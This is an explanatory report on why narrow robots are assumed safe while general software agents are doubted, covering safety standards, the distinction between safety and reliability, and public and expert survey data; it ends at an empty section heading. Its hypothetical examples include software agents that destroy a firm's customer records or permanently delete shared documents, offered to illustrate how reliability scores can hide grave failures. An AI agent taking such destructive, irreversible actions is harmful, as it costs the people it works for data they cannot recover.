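# Why narrow physical robots are assumed safe and general AI agents are doubted: perception, injury data, standards and policy

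## What is being compared when a robot is called safe and an agent unreliable?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, a vehicle or a humanoid. A software agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, accounts and files. Discussions of AI often contrast the two, and the usual view is that engineers know how to make a robot with one physical job safe, while nobody yet knows how to make a general software agent reliable. This view mixes three comparisons, and evidence on one does not settle the others.

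### The arm and the agent

A factory arm that loads a lathe takes a metal blank from a tray, places it in the lathe, waits for the cut, sets the finished piece on a conveyor and starts again. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote for its inspectors, lists machine loading as an ordinary use of industrial robots. It divides the equipment into four parts. The manipulator is the jointed arm, and the end-effector is the tool at its wrist, here a gripper. The control system contains the power source, the sensors and the computer. The teach pendant is a portable control device that a worker uses to teach the arm its job. During teaching, the arm moves at less than 250 millimetres a second to protect the person beside it. The controller stores the positions, and the arm then repeats them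 at working speed.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines a robot in its draft robotics vocabulary as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy here means the robot can do its intended task based on its current state and sensor readings, without human intervention. The definition doesn't require machine learning, and an arm that replays stored positions needs none. So the robot that people call safe when they compare it with an AI agent may hardly be an AI system, although OSHA notes that AI now lets some robots change their programmed movements as sensor readings change.

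Traditional industrial robots work in cells and cages away from people, according to *Robotics in the Workplace*, an overview from NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research. In a collaborative application, engineers design the task so that a person may share the workspace while the robot runs. These robots are often called cobots, and special standards limit how hard they may press or strike.

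Suppose a firm gives a software agent access to its customer accounts and shared files, and asks it to close dormant accounts and archive their papers. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses the steps. A program called a harness carries out the model's choices and returns the results to it. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the resulting loop as gathering context, taking an action, and observing the outcome. The agent might search the account list, open an account, read the date of the last payment, move the files, check that they arrived, and go on to the next customer.

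Nobody wrote the agent's sequence of steps beforehand. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) defines an agentic system as one that pursues a goal without "pre-defined behavioral scripts". The robot arm's program is such a script. The agent's limits are set by its action space, meaning the tools it has, the permissions it holds and the systems it can reach. An administrator can widen that space in a minute by granting one more permission.

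### Three differences in one contrast

The robot arm has a body, unlike the agent, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats this as a large difference. The paper sorts the environments where AI acts into simulated ones, such as a game; mediated ones, where a human stands between the AI's output and the world; and physical ones, where changes persist and nobody can simply reset them. On its scale of potential impact, a system with little power over a physical environment ranks the same as one with considerably more power over a mediated environment.

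That ranking makes sense for a chatbot that only gives advice, but it fits the account-closing agent poorly because no human stands between the agent and the files. Whether an action can be undone matters more here than whether it moves a physical object, since a deletion without a backup is as permanent as a crushed gearbox. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel partly allow for such direct action. They place Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools, mainly in the mediated class but add that it can affect the world more directly by sending commands to other software.

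The arm also does only one job, while the agent does many. A task is narrow when its actions, objects and surroundings are fixed in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the generality of AI systems from zero to five. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets a one. A Waymo self-driving car gets a two because driving is a bundle of related tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets a three. AlphaGo is the narrowest of these systems and is pure software, so having a narrow task is separate from having a body.

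The factory has to keep an industrial robot's task narrow, because the arm itself can do many jobs. ISO defines an industrial robot as reprogrammable and multipurpose. It distinguishes the control program, which determines what the robot can do and which only the manufacturer can alter after installation, from the task program, which specifies the particular job. With a new task program and a different tool, a robot that loads a lathe can become a welder. Even when the program stays the same, OSHA calls the robot's movement predictable only if the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant. It adds that programs are typically complex and that some movements are so infrequent that they can surprise a worker.

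A humanoid, a robot that looks and moves like a human, combines a robot arm's ability to hit someone with an agent's open-ended list of jobs when a general AI model directs it around a house. A walking humanoid is usually also actively balanced, meaning it falls over if its control stops, so cutting the power does not make it harmless.

The last difference is that people judge the robot on safety, meaning whether it will hurt anyone, and the agent on reliability, meaning whether it will get the work right. Both criteria apply to every system in the table below.

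| System | Body | Range of tasks | A reliability failure | A safety failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm that loads a lathe | Physical | Narrow | Misses a blank and halts | Strikes the worker who is clearing a jam |
| General-purpose humanoid in a home | Physical | General | Leaves half the dishes unwashed | Falls on a child |
| Spam filter | Software | Narrow | Lets an advertisement through | Permanently discards a hospital's message to a patient |
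| Agent that manages accounts and files | Software | General | Leaves some dormant accounts open | Deletes the records of active customers |

The usual comparison sets the safety of a narrow physical robot against the reliability of a general software agent, so the body, the range of tasks and the question all differ at once. If the robot comes out ahead, the reason could be its body, its fixed task or that safety is an easier question than reliability. A fair test changes one of these at a time, for example by comparing injuries from a general-purpose humanoid with injuries from a single-task robot arm.

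### Why safety and reliability come apart

Engineers use "safe" and "unreliable" more strictly than people do in ordinary speech. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a possible source of harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, and safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Which risks are tolerable depends on society's current values.

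A safe machine therefore still carries some risk. The public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which ISO/IEC calls a misunderstanding. Its guide advises against using the word where a plainer one will do, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet". Two people can also agree on how often robots injure workers and still disagree about whether robots are safe, if they tolerate different levels of risk.

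Safety is also a property of the whole application. OSHA warns that a robot able to lift only three kilograms may look harmless but do very dangerous work. A small arm that swings a blade is one example.

Reliability is different from safety. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on accidents in complex systems since the 1980s, gives the standard definition in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Meeting those requirements does not guarantee safety. A driver who brakes too late can hit the car in front even when the brakes work as specified.

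This definition suits the lathe loader well, since a factory can write down what counts as a loaded part. It is harder to apply to the agent, because someone must decide what counts as a dormant account and what the agent should do with one that has an open complaint. Leveson observes that nothing can count as a failure where nobody has specified or assumed any requirements. A reliability figure for a general agent therefore depends heavily on the chosen tasks and marking scheme.

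Leveson argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed during its descent. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded, which was normal and expected. The software interpreted the signals as touchdown, as its engineers had been told it should, and shut off the descent engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not foreseen how they would interact. A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe, such as a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while leaking poison into the neighbourhood.

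The reverse case is a fail-safe system, which engineers design to fail into a safe state, such as standing still without power, in which the machine can do no further harm. Safety and reliability sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often but at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse. A controller that enters a safe state whenever conditions are uncertain protects people but gets less done.

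People, including engineers, confuse safety with reliability. In an interview with MIT News, Leveson traced this habit to older electromechanical machines. Engineers could test those machines exhaustively and remove design errors before use, which left failing parts and human operators as the causes of accidents. Better parts therefore meant fewer accidents. Systems that contain a lot of software cannot be tested exhaustively.

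### Two systems that both succeed 99% of the time

Suppose the lathe loader handles 1,000 parts in an eight-hour shift and halts ten times because the gripper missed. It completes 99% of its cycles but stops about every 48 minutes, so the production manager has good reason to call it unreliable. It is still safe, because at each halt the arm stands still until a worker has cleared the tray and restarted it, and nobody gets hurt.

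A robot arm that halts ten times a shift because its gripper is unreliable is safe only if it stays still while a worker's hand is in its path. Each halt brings a worker within reach of the machine, and OSHA notes that faulty sensors create hazards for the people who come to deal with them. Functional safety is the part of safety that relies on a control function, such as this stop, working when it is needed. If the stop cannot be relied on, the unreliable gripper becomes a safety problem too, because each failure sends someone into the danger zone.

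Suppose the software agent completes 99 of 100 tasks correctly and in the last one destroys the firm's customer records. Its success rate is also 99%, so that measure alone doesn't distinguish it from the arm. If each later task independently carries the same 1% chance of destroying the records, the agent has only a 37% chance of getting through the next 100 without doing it again.

Whether a failure that injures nobody counts as a safety failure depends on how safety is defined. ISO/IEC counts damage to property as harm, though whether that includes data is open to argument. Leveson explicitly says that safety can cover financial losses and losses of information. If safety means only freedom from bodily injury, almost every software agent is safe by definition, and comparing agents with robots tells us little. With the wider definition, we can ask the same question about a robot arm and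 a software agent.

Researchers who measure agents have run into the same problem from the other side. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, imagine two file-management agents that each get 80% of tasks right. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder. The other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. A test of accuracy rates them equal, and no office would. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score safety by multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by how bad the breach is on average:

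safety score = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor breach, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a grave one. The agent that destroyed the records committed one grave breach in 100 tasks, so it scores 1 − (0.01 × 1) = 0.99. An agent that commits four minor breaches in 100 tasks gets the same score, 1 − (0.04 × 0.25) = 0.99, so even a formula made for the purpose can hide an event as serious as the destruction of the records.

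Rabanser and colleagues class safety as one of four dimensions of reliability, along with consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave it out of the overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Their use of "reliability" therefore differs from Leveson's, and a researcher who calls agents "unreliable" may mean that they are erratic, harmful, or both. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards institute, is closer to Leveson and lists "valid and reliable" and "safe" as separate characteristics.

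*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. It also covers whether a system can recover from failure. With a tested backup, the destroyed records could be restored in an afternoon, though the agent would be no more reliable.

### Four claims behind the contrast

The everyday contrast rests on four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

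- People assume that robots are safe. This concerns perceived risk, meaning how dangerous people judge something to be, and only surveys and experiments can settle it.
- Robots are safe. Injury records bear on this, but a count of injuries means little without the exposure behind it: the hours, miles, robots or tasks over which harm could have occurred.
- Software agents are unreliable. Testing this takes repeated runs on stated tasks, with a separate account of how much damage the failures do. Some researchers already draw a strong conclusion, as the title *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) makes plain.
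- The contrast distorts policy. To show this, one would need rules or priorities that follow the intuition where the evidence points elsewhere.

The policy claim depends on the other three. For instance, if people fear robots more than software, any distortion in policy may be in the opposite direction, with too much caution about robots and too little about AI agents.

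## Does the public think robots are safer than software AI?

The public mostly does not think robots are safer than software AI. When pollsters in Britain asked about both in the same survey, people were about as worried about robot carers as about software that assesses welfare claims. They worried most about driverless cars and autonomous weapons, which are both physical machines. People are much more positive about robots that lift heavy loads or work in warehouses.

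Polls are an imperfect guide to perceived risk because pollsters seldom ask whether a machine is safe. Instead, they ask whether people feel concerned, see a benefit, or would rather have a human do the job. Someone who believes a robot nurse would never hurt them may still want a human one, and someone may keep a robot vacuum cleaner despite tripping over it every week.

### Direct comparisons

In *ChatGPT and Machines?*, Caroei, Potinteu and Said surveyed 395 people in Germany, using quotas to make the sample resemble the population. Participants evaluated AI and robots in service, security and medical settings, and wrote down the words each technology brought to mind. They saw robots more positively overall but consistently preferred AI, especially for services in which a human keeps a lot of control.

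Neither result measures safety. A person can feel warmly about robots and still prefer an AI program because it is cheaper or already on their phone. People most often associated robots with the word "Machine" but strongly associated AI with ChatGPT, so many of them were probably comparing a broad class of equipment with one familiar chatbot.

The word associations relate more directly to danger. Twelve percent of participants, or about 47 people, associated AI with "Danger". These people tended to see robots as risky too and had no clear preference between the two, so this result is weak evidence that the public thinks robots are safer than AI. They were also older and had less formal education.

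An earlier British survey dealt with risk more directly. The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, commissioned it for a 2017 report on machine learning. Rodriguez reported in *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* that people found AI in household robots and self-driving cars scarier than AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. Their greatest worry was that a robot would act on what it had learned and physically hurt them. The Royal Society's report attributed the higher perceived risk of embodied uses to "concerns about physical harm".

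This is the opposite of assuming that robots are safe, but the choice of examples may have widened the gap between robots and software. The researchers illustrated medical AI with a striking 2011 study of breast cancer diagnosis, which left participants confident that the software would not misdiagnose anyone. Julia Powles, a researcher at Cornell, objected that nobody had shown this for computer diagnosis in general. People who hear about a robot that might run into them and a diagnostic program that seems never to err will naturally rate the robot as riskier. They might have ranked the two differently if they had heard about a program that missed a tumour.

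### Care robots beside chatbots and welfare software

The strongest British evidence comes from two large surveys with random samples. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), which the Ada Lovelace Institute produced with the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. The sample came from a panel that recruits its members at random, and 62% of those invited took part.

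Everyone answered questions about the same eight uses of AI, so the same people judged both robots and software. They said how beneficial they thought each use would be and, separately, how concerned they were about it. The table gives the results for six of the eight.

| Use of AI | Body | Concerned | See it as beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Physical | 75% | 45% |
| Mental health chatbots | Software | 63% | 36% |
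| Assessing eligibility for welfare | Software | 59% | 47% |
| Robotic care assistants | Physical | 58% | 55% |
| General-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT | Software | 47% | 63% |
| Facial recognition in policing | Software | 39% | 91% |

The Ada Lovelace Institute concludes that people are more concerned about robotics than about other technologies. This is true of driverless cars, but slightly fewer people were worried about care robots than about welfare software or mental health chatbots.

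The purpose of a system seems to matter at least as much as its physical form. Concern about the two physical uses differs by 17 percentage points. People are fairly relaxed about chatbots like ChatGPT, but concern about mental health chatbots is 16 points higher, even though they may run on the same sort of language model.

The researchers subtracted each person's rating of concern from their rating of benefit. The first survey scored each answer from 0 to 3, so the difference could range from −3 to 3. In the 2024 survey, care robots averaged −0.07, almost an even balance. They fell between two kinds of software, general-purpose language models (0.38) and mental health chatbots (−0.56).

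Respondents also saw a list of specific concerns about each use and could tick as many as they liked. For care robots, 59% ticked that the robot could be unsafe and hurt people, and 40% ticked that it could be unreliable and delay urgent care. On this measure, more people doubted the robot's safety than its reliability, even though safety is commonly assumed to be the robot's strong point.

Answers about mental health chatbots followed the same order: 62% worried about misleading advice that might lead to harm, and 37% about unreliability that might delay help. The public appears to take harm from a chatbot's advice about as seriously as physical harm from a robot. The comparison is rough, because the researchers wrote a different list of concerns for each technology. The list for general-purpose language models, for instance, had no entry about hurting people. The closest was offensive or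 harmful content, which 47% selected.

By far the most common concern about care robots, shared by some 82% of people surveyed, was that patients would miss out on contact with human carers. Part of the public's concern is about loneliness, which a perfect safety record would not remove. Only 24% had heard of robotic care assistants before, so most were judging a machine that was new to them.

### The vacuum cleaner and the missile

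The first survey included a simple household robot, which is not among those eight uses. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 2023) surveyed 4,010 adults in Britain in November and December 2022 about 17 uses of AI. Each person considered nine of them. About 2,000 people answered questions about robot vacuum cleaners, and about 2,000 others about care robots.

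Respondents were asked, "To what extent are you concerned about the use of this technology?" More than half were concerned about each of six uses. Driverless cars came first at 72%, followed by autonomous weapons at 71%. The other four were all software: targeted advertising for products and for political parties, the screening of job applicants, and virtual healthcare assistants.

Public concern about a missile that picks its own target is weak evidence of whether a body makes AI seem dangerous, because missiles are built to destroy things. The robot vacuum cleaner is a better test of the narrow physical robot because it has one job, moves slowly and weighs little. Even so, 40% of respondents ticked that it was a safety hazard because people might trip on it, and 45% that it would be unreliable, for example because its sensors might miss a step.

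People still saw more benefit than cause for concern in this robot, and 84% thought it would help those who have difficulty with manual tasks. The public does not assume that even this robot is free of hazards, but people seem to accept the hazard because a stumble is usually minor and the machine is useful. Engineers use similar reasoning to decide whether a risk is tolerable.

Almost the same proportion, 41%, ticked a box saying that a care robot could hurt people. A fall from a robot's arms would usually be far worse than a stumble over a vacuum cleaner, but each counts as one ticked box. These lists show which hazards people recognise, but not how likely or severe they expect the harm to be.

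Two years later, the share who thought care robots could hurt people had risen from 41% to 59%. None of the other listed concerns about care robots rose by more than eight points. Overall opinion also moved from slightly favourable to slightly unfavourable. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that comparisons between the two surveys are only indicative because the samples differed. The wording of this item also changed slightly, and concern grew about every other use covered by both surveys. Still, these results don't suggest that the British public is starting to assume that robots are safe.

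### Lifting a crate and caring for a person

Opinion about robots depends heavily on the job. In Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026), 68% of adults prefer a robot to a human for lifting and transporting heavy items, but only 12% would choose one to care for the sick, the elderly or children. The figures come from a survey of 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries by the research firm Vitreous World in October and November 2025.

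Hexagon has a commercial interest in the survey's results. The measurement-technology company also makes robots, and has promoted a humanoid, AEON, for factory work such as tending machines and inspecting parts. One of its executives concludes from the survey that the path to adoption "runs through industry", which is AEON's intended market. The percentages may be sound, but Hexagon chose which ones to publicise and how to explain them.

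| Task | Adults who prefer a robot |
|---|---|
| Lifting and transporting heavy items | 68% |
| Carrying and delivering | 54% |
| Monitoring hazards | 52% |
| Cleaning shared spaces | 50% |
| Looking up information | 50% |
| Caring for the sick, the elderly or children | 12% |

These questions measure what people want and don't directly measure whether they think robots are safe. For caregiving, 71% wanted a human and 12% wanted a robot, while 17% chose neither. Many of the 71% might accept a robot's help if no human were available. Hexagon reported that 45% of adults were comfortable with robots helping in hospitals and clinics, almost four times the share who wanted a robot caregiver.

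How a question is worded also affects the answer. Blay Whitby, a technology ethicist quoted by Hexagon, says most people answer no when asked whether they want a robot to care for them, but yes when asked whether technology should help them stay independent at home for longer. He says the technology is the same in both cases.

The Hexagon and British surveys both cover lifting, and the answers differ according to what the robot lifts. Two-thirds of Hexagon's respondents would have a robot lift heavy items. In the 2024 British survey, only 37% thought a robot would be more effective than a professional carer at tasks such as lifting patients out of bed, and 42% thought it would be less effective. Lifting a patient is not a narrow task in the way that lifting a crate is, because a patient may shift, panic or be in pain, and must be set down gently.

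Comfort with robots also depends on where they are used. Adults are most comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses, at 63%, compared with 46% for the home and 39% for classrooms. Burkhard Boeckem, Hexagon's chief technology officer, attributes this to well-defined tasks and mature safety cases in industry. He may be right, but it could also simply be that most adults don't work in a factory, so a robot there poses no danger to them or their children.

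Half of the respondents named improved safety as a main benefit of robots in such work. This is the survey's closest result to a belief that robots are safe, but it probably reflects a belief that robots make the job less dangerous overall. A robot that lifts steel beams spares a worker's back even if it is unsafe to stand beside, so people can reasonably hold this belief and still keep well clear of the robot.

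### What people fear will go wrong

Three months earlier, Hexagon published results on worry from the same survey in *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026). Across the nine countries, an average of 42% of adults chose "I feel worried (something might go wrong)" to describe their feelings about robots. The share was highest in the UK (52%), followed by the US and Brazil (both 45%), and lowest in South Korea (29%).

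"Something might go wrong" could mean a broken arm, a stopped production line or a stolen password. A further question about the growing use of robots at work separates these possibilities. The most common worry, at 51%, was that someone would hack or misuse robots and put data and systems at risk, a security failure that could equally happen to a software agent. Fewer people, 41%, worried about physical malfunction or harm, the same share as worried about job losses.

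Hexagon also infers that anxiety rises when people think about physical AI rather than software they already use every day, but its evidence doesn't establish this. It found that 61% of UK adults had used AI in the previous three months, yet 52% were worried about robots. It reports no matching question about worry over software to compare with the 52%. Some of the worry about "robots" may well be worry about chatbots, since 56% of UK adults told the pollsters that they consider AI chatbots to be robots, and in China the figure was 76%.

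The blurred category also affects the list of preferred tasks. Half of adults would rather have a robot than a human look up information, a job where a body is little use. A poll about robots therefore doesn't necessarily measure opinions of embodied AI, even though Hexagon defined a robot as a machine and gave examples that build products or deliver goods.

Hexagon's main explanation is that people worry less where they see robots more often. The survey results partly fit this. British adults are the most worried and the least likely to have seen or used a robot in real life, at 30%. Chinese adults are the most likely to have done so, at 75%, compared with only 38% of Germans, according to Workplace Insight's *The British seem more worried about robots than anybody else*. Yet the same proportion of adults in China and Germany, 44%, are worried.

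The British surveys offer better evidence on familiarity because they compare people within one country and adjust for age, sex and education. In both, people who had already heard of care robots were more likely to think the benefits outweighed the concerns. Hearing about a technology may reassure people, or people who like technology may hear about it sooner.

### Wheels, legs and soft arms

A robot's form affects how safe it looks, though the experiments on this are small or hard to interpret. In *Robots in the City*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked about safety directly, which most pollsters do not. They showed 25 people pairs of images of the same street in Seoul and asked which place looked safer. Each image showed the street with no robot, a small wheeled delivery robot or a humanoid. Each person made 18 choices and could not choose a tie.

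People judged the street with the delivery robot safer than the empty one in 59% of trials, and the street with the humanoid safer than the empty one in only 28%. When they compared the two robots directly, they chose the humanoid 24% of the time. The sample was so small that 59% is hard to distinguish from an even split, but the doubts about the humanoid are much clearer.

Respondents chose a street with a robot over an empty one more often at night than by day. The share rose from 51% to 68% of trials for the delivery robot and from 19% to 37% for the humanoid. Some respondents felt safer with a robot on a dark street, while others worried about an unfamiliar humanoid or a malfunction. People can therefore see a robot as protection as well as a hazard, which polls about robots at work rarely address.

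The experiment cannot separate the effects of a robot's shape and its job. Jang and colleagues told participants that the delivery robot brought parcels and food, and that the humanoid patrolled for security and assisted pedestrians. A security patrol may suggest that a street needs guarding, whatever the robot's shape. The humanoid's job was also broader, so the result could equally reflect greater trust in narrow robots or a dislike of legs and faces. Including a wheeled security robot and a humanoid that delivers parcels would have helped to separate these effects.

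Most of the judgements in the paper came from two language models playing 500 invented personas. Like the human respondents, the models ranked the humanoid last, but they chose it over the delivery robot far less often than people did, in 4% and 7% of matched trials. The sample of 25 people is small, but the models are not a good substitute for it.

Making a robot soft also seems to improve how people view it. In *Informing Robot Design through Early Public Engagement*, Fenn, Estadieu and colleagues had people draw maps of the risks and benefits they saw in a conventional rigid robot intended for either care or rescue work. Participants then read about a soft version of the same robot and revised their maps. Their evaluations became more positive, and they added ideas about safety, comfort and adaptability.

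People also had new worries about soft robots, including fragility and emotional dependence, while they credited rigid ones with precision and robustness. Everyone read about the rigid robot first, so the improvement could partly come from considering the subject a second time or from the soft robot being presented as new. To rule this out, half the participants would have had to read about the soft robot first.

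In Hexagon's survey, 28% of adults preferred robots that look like machines and 22% preferred human-like ones. Koetsier (2026), in *People Don’t Want Humanoid Robots … Until This Happens*, reports a survey with much more negative results, in which 78% felt negative about humanoids, for reasons ranging from lost jobs to feeling unsafe. Of the few who had interacted with one, 88% had a positive experience. However, people who seek out a humanoid may already have liked the idea, and a pleasant demonstration is not evidence that they would trust the robot around a toddler.

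### Which robots people treat as safe

People come closest to assuming that robots are safe when the robots lift, carry or clean in industrial settings. Most adults would let robots do heavy lifting, and most are comfortable with robots in warehouses. But people can be comfortable with a robot, or prefer it for a job, while knowing that it is dangerous at close range. In the UK, a majority thinks that robots that hold, wash or dress someone could hurt people.

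These surveys barely test whether the public doubts general software agents. The British respondents judged chatbots, facial recognition and software that assesses claims or scans, but not an agent that can move money or delete files on its own. Their fairly mild concern about ChatGPT in 2024 is weak evidence of how they would view such an agent now.

To test whether people think robots are safer than software, a pollster would have to ask about robots and programs that do similar jobs. Examples include an arm that sorts parcels and a program that sorts invoices, or a household humanoid and an agent with access to the family's bank accounts. For each, people would rate how likely harm is and how bad it would be before saying whether they would want it.

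## Do experts judge the two kinds of AI differently from the public?

AI researchers see much less risk than the public does in AI that drives cars or flies planes. The two groups are closer on software that approves loans, and they rate the risk of software that hires and dismisses people almost identically. These results come from a survey of academics and the German public, and a larger American survey found a difference in the same direction on driving. Neither survey covered humanoids or software agents, or specifically recruited robot-safety engineers.

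### How the two groups rated 71 possible futures

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of 1,100 members of the German public with those of 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. A peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in the journal AI & Society in 2026. The answers date from early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT came out, according to *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026).

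The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from "independently drives automobiles" to "destroys humanity". Each participant rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales for how likely the development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it overall. The researchers also asked about risk to society, but dropped that question from the analysis because the answers closely matched those on personal risk.

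They then converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to 100, on which one step of the original scale equals 40 points. Averaged over all 71 statements, experts rated the risk at 19 and the public at 35. Experts gave higher ratings than the public for likelihood (25 against 13), benefit (15 against −5) and overall value (−4 against −20), though their rating for overall value was still slightly negative. These gaps are statistically significant but small, at about half a step or less.

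Experts also gave risk less weight. Brauner and colleagues fitted an equation for each group that predicts how a person values AI from the risk and benefit that person sees in it. With ratings expressed from −1 to 1, the results were:

experts: value = −0.10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

public: value = −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

Benefit therefore counted about three times as much as risk among experts and about twice as much among the public. If two members of the public see equal benefit in AI but one rates it a full step riskier, the equation predicts that the one who sees more risk will value AI 14 points lower. For two experts, the difference is 8 points.

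The equations describe a pattern in the answers and don't prove that anyone weighed risk against benefit in this way. People who saw more risk tended to see less benefit, and this link was stronger among the public (a correlation of −0.64) than among experts (−0.30). Someone who dislikes AI may rate it as both dangerous and useless, so the public's risk scores probably reflect a good deal of general dislike.

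### Cars and planes compared with loans and hiring

The table below groups Brauner and colleagues' statements by whether the AI has a body, using their published averages. They did not use or test this grouping, so the comparison is an interpretation of their data. A positive gap means the public saw more risk than the experts.

| Within ten years, AI... | Type | Risk, experts | Risk, public | Gap |
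|---|---|---|---|---|
| takes off, flies and lands planes | Physical | −13 | 37 | 50 |
| drives cars | Physical | −11 | 36 | 47 |
| determines warfare | Unclear | 72 | 66 | −6 |
| is a conversation partner in elderly care | Unclear | −23 | −6 | 17 |
| helps me with my tasks | Software | −35 | 2 | 37 |
| decides on medical treatments | Software | 13 | 46 | 33 |
| makes medical diagnoses | Software | 5 | 21 | 16 |
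| decides who gets an important loan | Software | 29 | 42 | 13 |
| decides on hiring, promotion and dismissal | Software | 56 | 58 | 2 |
| writes news independently | Software | 70 | 50 | −20 |

The gaps for planes and cars are among the five largest of the 71. The other three concern broad hopes, such as AI that creates many jobs or explains its decisions, rather than particular machines.

Most of the gap on cars and planes comes from the experts' ratings. The public rated the risk of both at about its average for all 71 statements, and thought AI would be riskier deciding on medical treatments or dismissals than driving. Experts rated cars and planes about 30 points below their own average. Driverless cars topped the list of worries in the British polls, but these German respondents didn't rate them as especially risky. They did think driverless cars were more likely to become a reality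 than anything else in the 71 statements.

These academics showed something like the usual contrast. They saw little risk in a self-driving car and a lot in software that writes news or picks staff. But whether the AI has a body doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the experts rated a software helper as less risky than either vehicle. They also saw more risk than the public did in 17 of the 71 scenarios, including AI that favours certain groups of people and AI that monitors behaviour in public.

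A system's power over people may matter more than its physical form. According to Petrova, an exploratory analysis in the published study groups the scenarios by how people rated them. One cluster held supportive systems, such as health monitors and city planning tools, and the other held autonomous, dominant systems that make political decisions or determine warfare. Both clusters could include machines and software.

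Only two scenarios in the table are clearly physical, and both are vehicles. "Determines warfare" could mean a drone that picks its target or a program that plans a campaign, and a conversation partner in elderly care could be a robot or a voice on a tablet. None of the statements involves a factory arm or a household robot. "Risk" could mean a lost job or a loss of privacy as well as an injury.

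The expert averages are also rough, because 119 experts rated 15 statements each, which gave each statement only about 25 expert ratings. If those ratings varied as much as expert ratings did overall, each average has a margin of error of about 25 points either way. The gaps between experts and the public are too large to put down to chance for cars and planes, but not for loans and diagnoses. The data also can't show that experts and the public differ more about planes than about medical treatment decisions.

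### American experts on driving

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a check with a much larger group of experts. In the second half of 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the US. It asked both groups whether today's AI would do each of eight jobs better than, worse than or about as well as people who do them for a living. Driving was the only physical job. The table covers six of the eight.

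| Job | Experts: AI better | Public: AI better | Experts: AI worse | Public: AI worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving someone from place to place | 51% | 19% | 26% | 37% |
| Providing customer service | 42% | 19% | 38% | 47% |
| Deciding who gets a loan | 41% | 19% | 31% | 39% |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 41% | 26% | 31% | 33% |
| Writing a news story | 33% | 19% | 47% | 41% |
| Making a hiring decision | 19% | 11% | 55% | 51% |

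Experts and the public differed most on driving, with a gap of 32 percentage points in the share who thought AI would do better. Some of this gap reflects uncertainty, since 23% of the public and 5% of experts said they weren't sure. Without those people, the gap is still about 29 points.

Driving is again unusual because of the experts' confidence. They rated AI more highly at driving than at any of the other seven jobs. The American public was no more doubtful about AI drivers than about AI loan officers, and was more doubtful about AI in customer service and hiring.

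A "better" AI driver could be safer or more punctual, so the answers mix safety with reliability. Driving is also only one physical job, so it can't show how experts view robots in general, and Pew's questions about employment suggest that it is a special case. Asked about the next 20 years, 62% of experts but only 33% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers. For factory workers, the public was slightly more likely than experts to expect losses, at 67% against 60%. These forecasts are about jobs, not safety, but they don't suggest that experts have unusual faith in physical AI as a whole.

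### Humanoids and agents

No known study has had the same experts estimate both how often a humanoid would injure someone and how often a software agent would fail at its work. Brauner and colleagues come closest. Their experts rated both vehicles and software, but they gave impressions of risk on a six-point scale. A rating of "fairly risky" could mean that the expert expects one injury in a thousand hours or one in a million.

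Some surveys cover only one kind of AI. *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025) describes a survey in which people from the meat industry tried out a robot and then rated from 1 to 7 how safe they felt around it and how much they felt they had to monitor it. These experts know the hazards of a meat plant, and a question about a robot they have just used is much more concrete than one about AI in ten years' time. But their answers measure perceived risk, not how often the robot would cut someone.

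A robot-safety engineer might reasonably refuse to give one figure for all humanoids, and so might an AI researcher asked for one figure for all agents, because each figure depends on the job and on what the system can do.

Even large studies of AI risk can fail to separate the two kinds of AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to assess 24 categories of risk. One category, weapons and cyberattacks, covers both autonomous weapons and malware, so a high score could reflect fear of armed machines or of software that shuts down hospital computers.

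### Who counts as an expert

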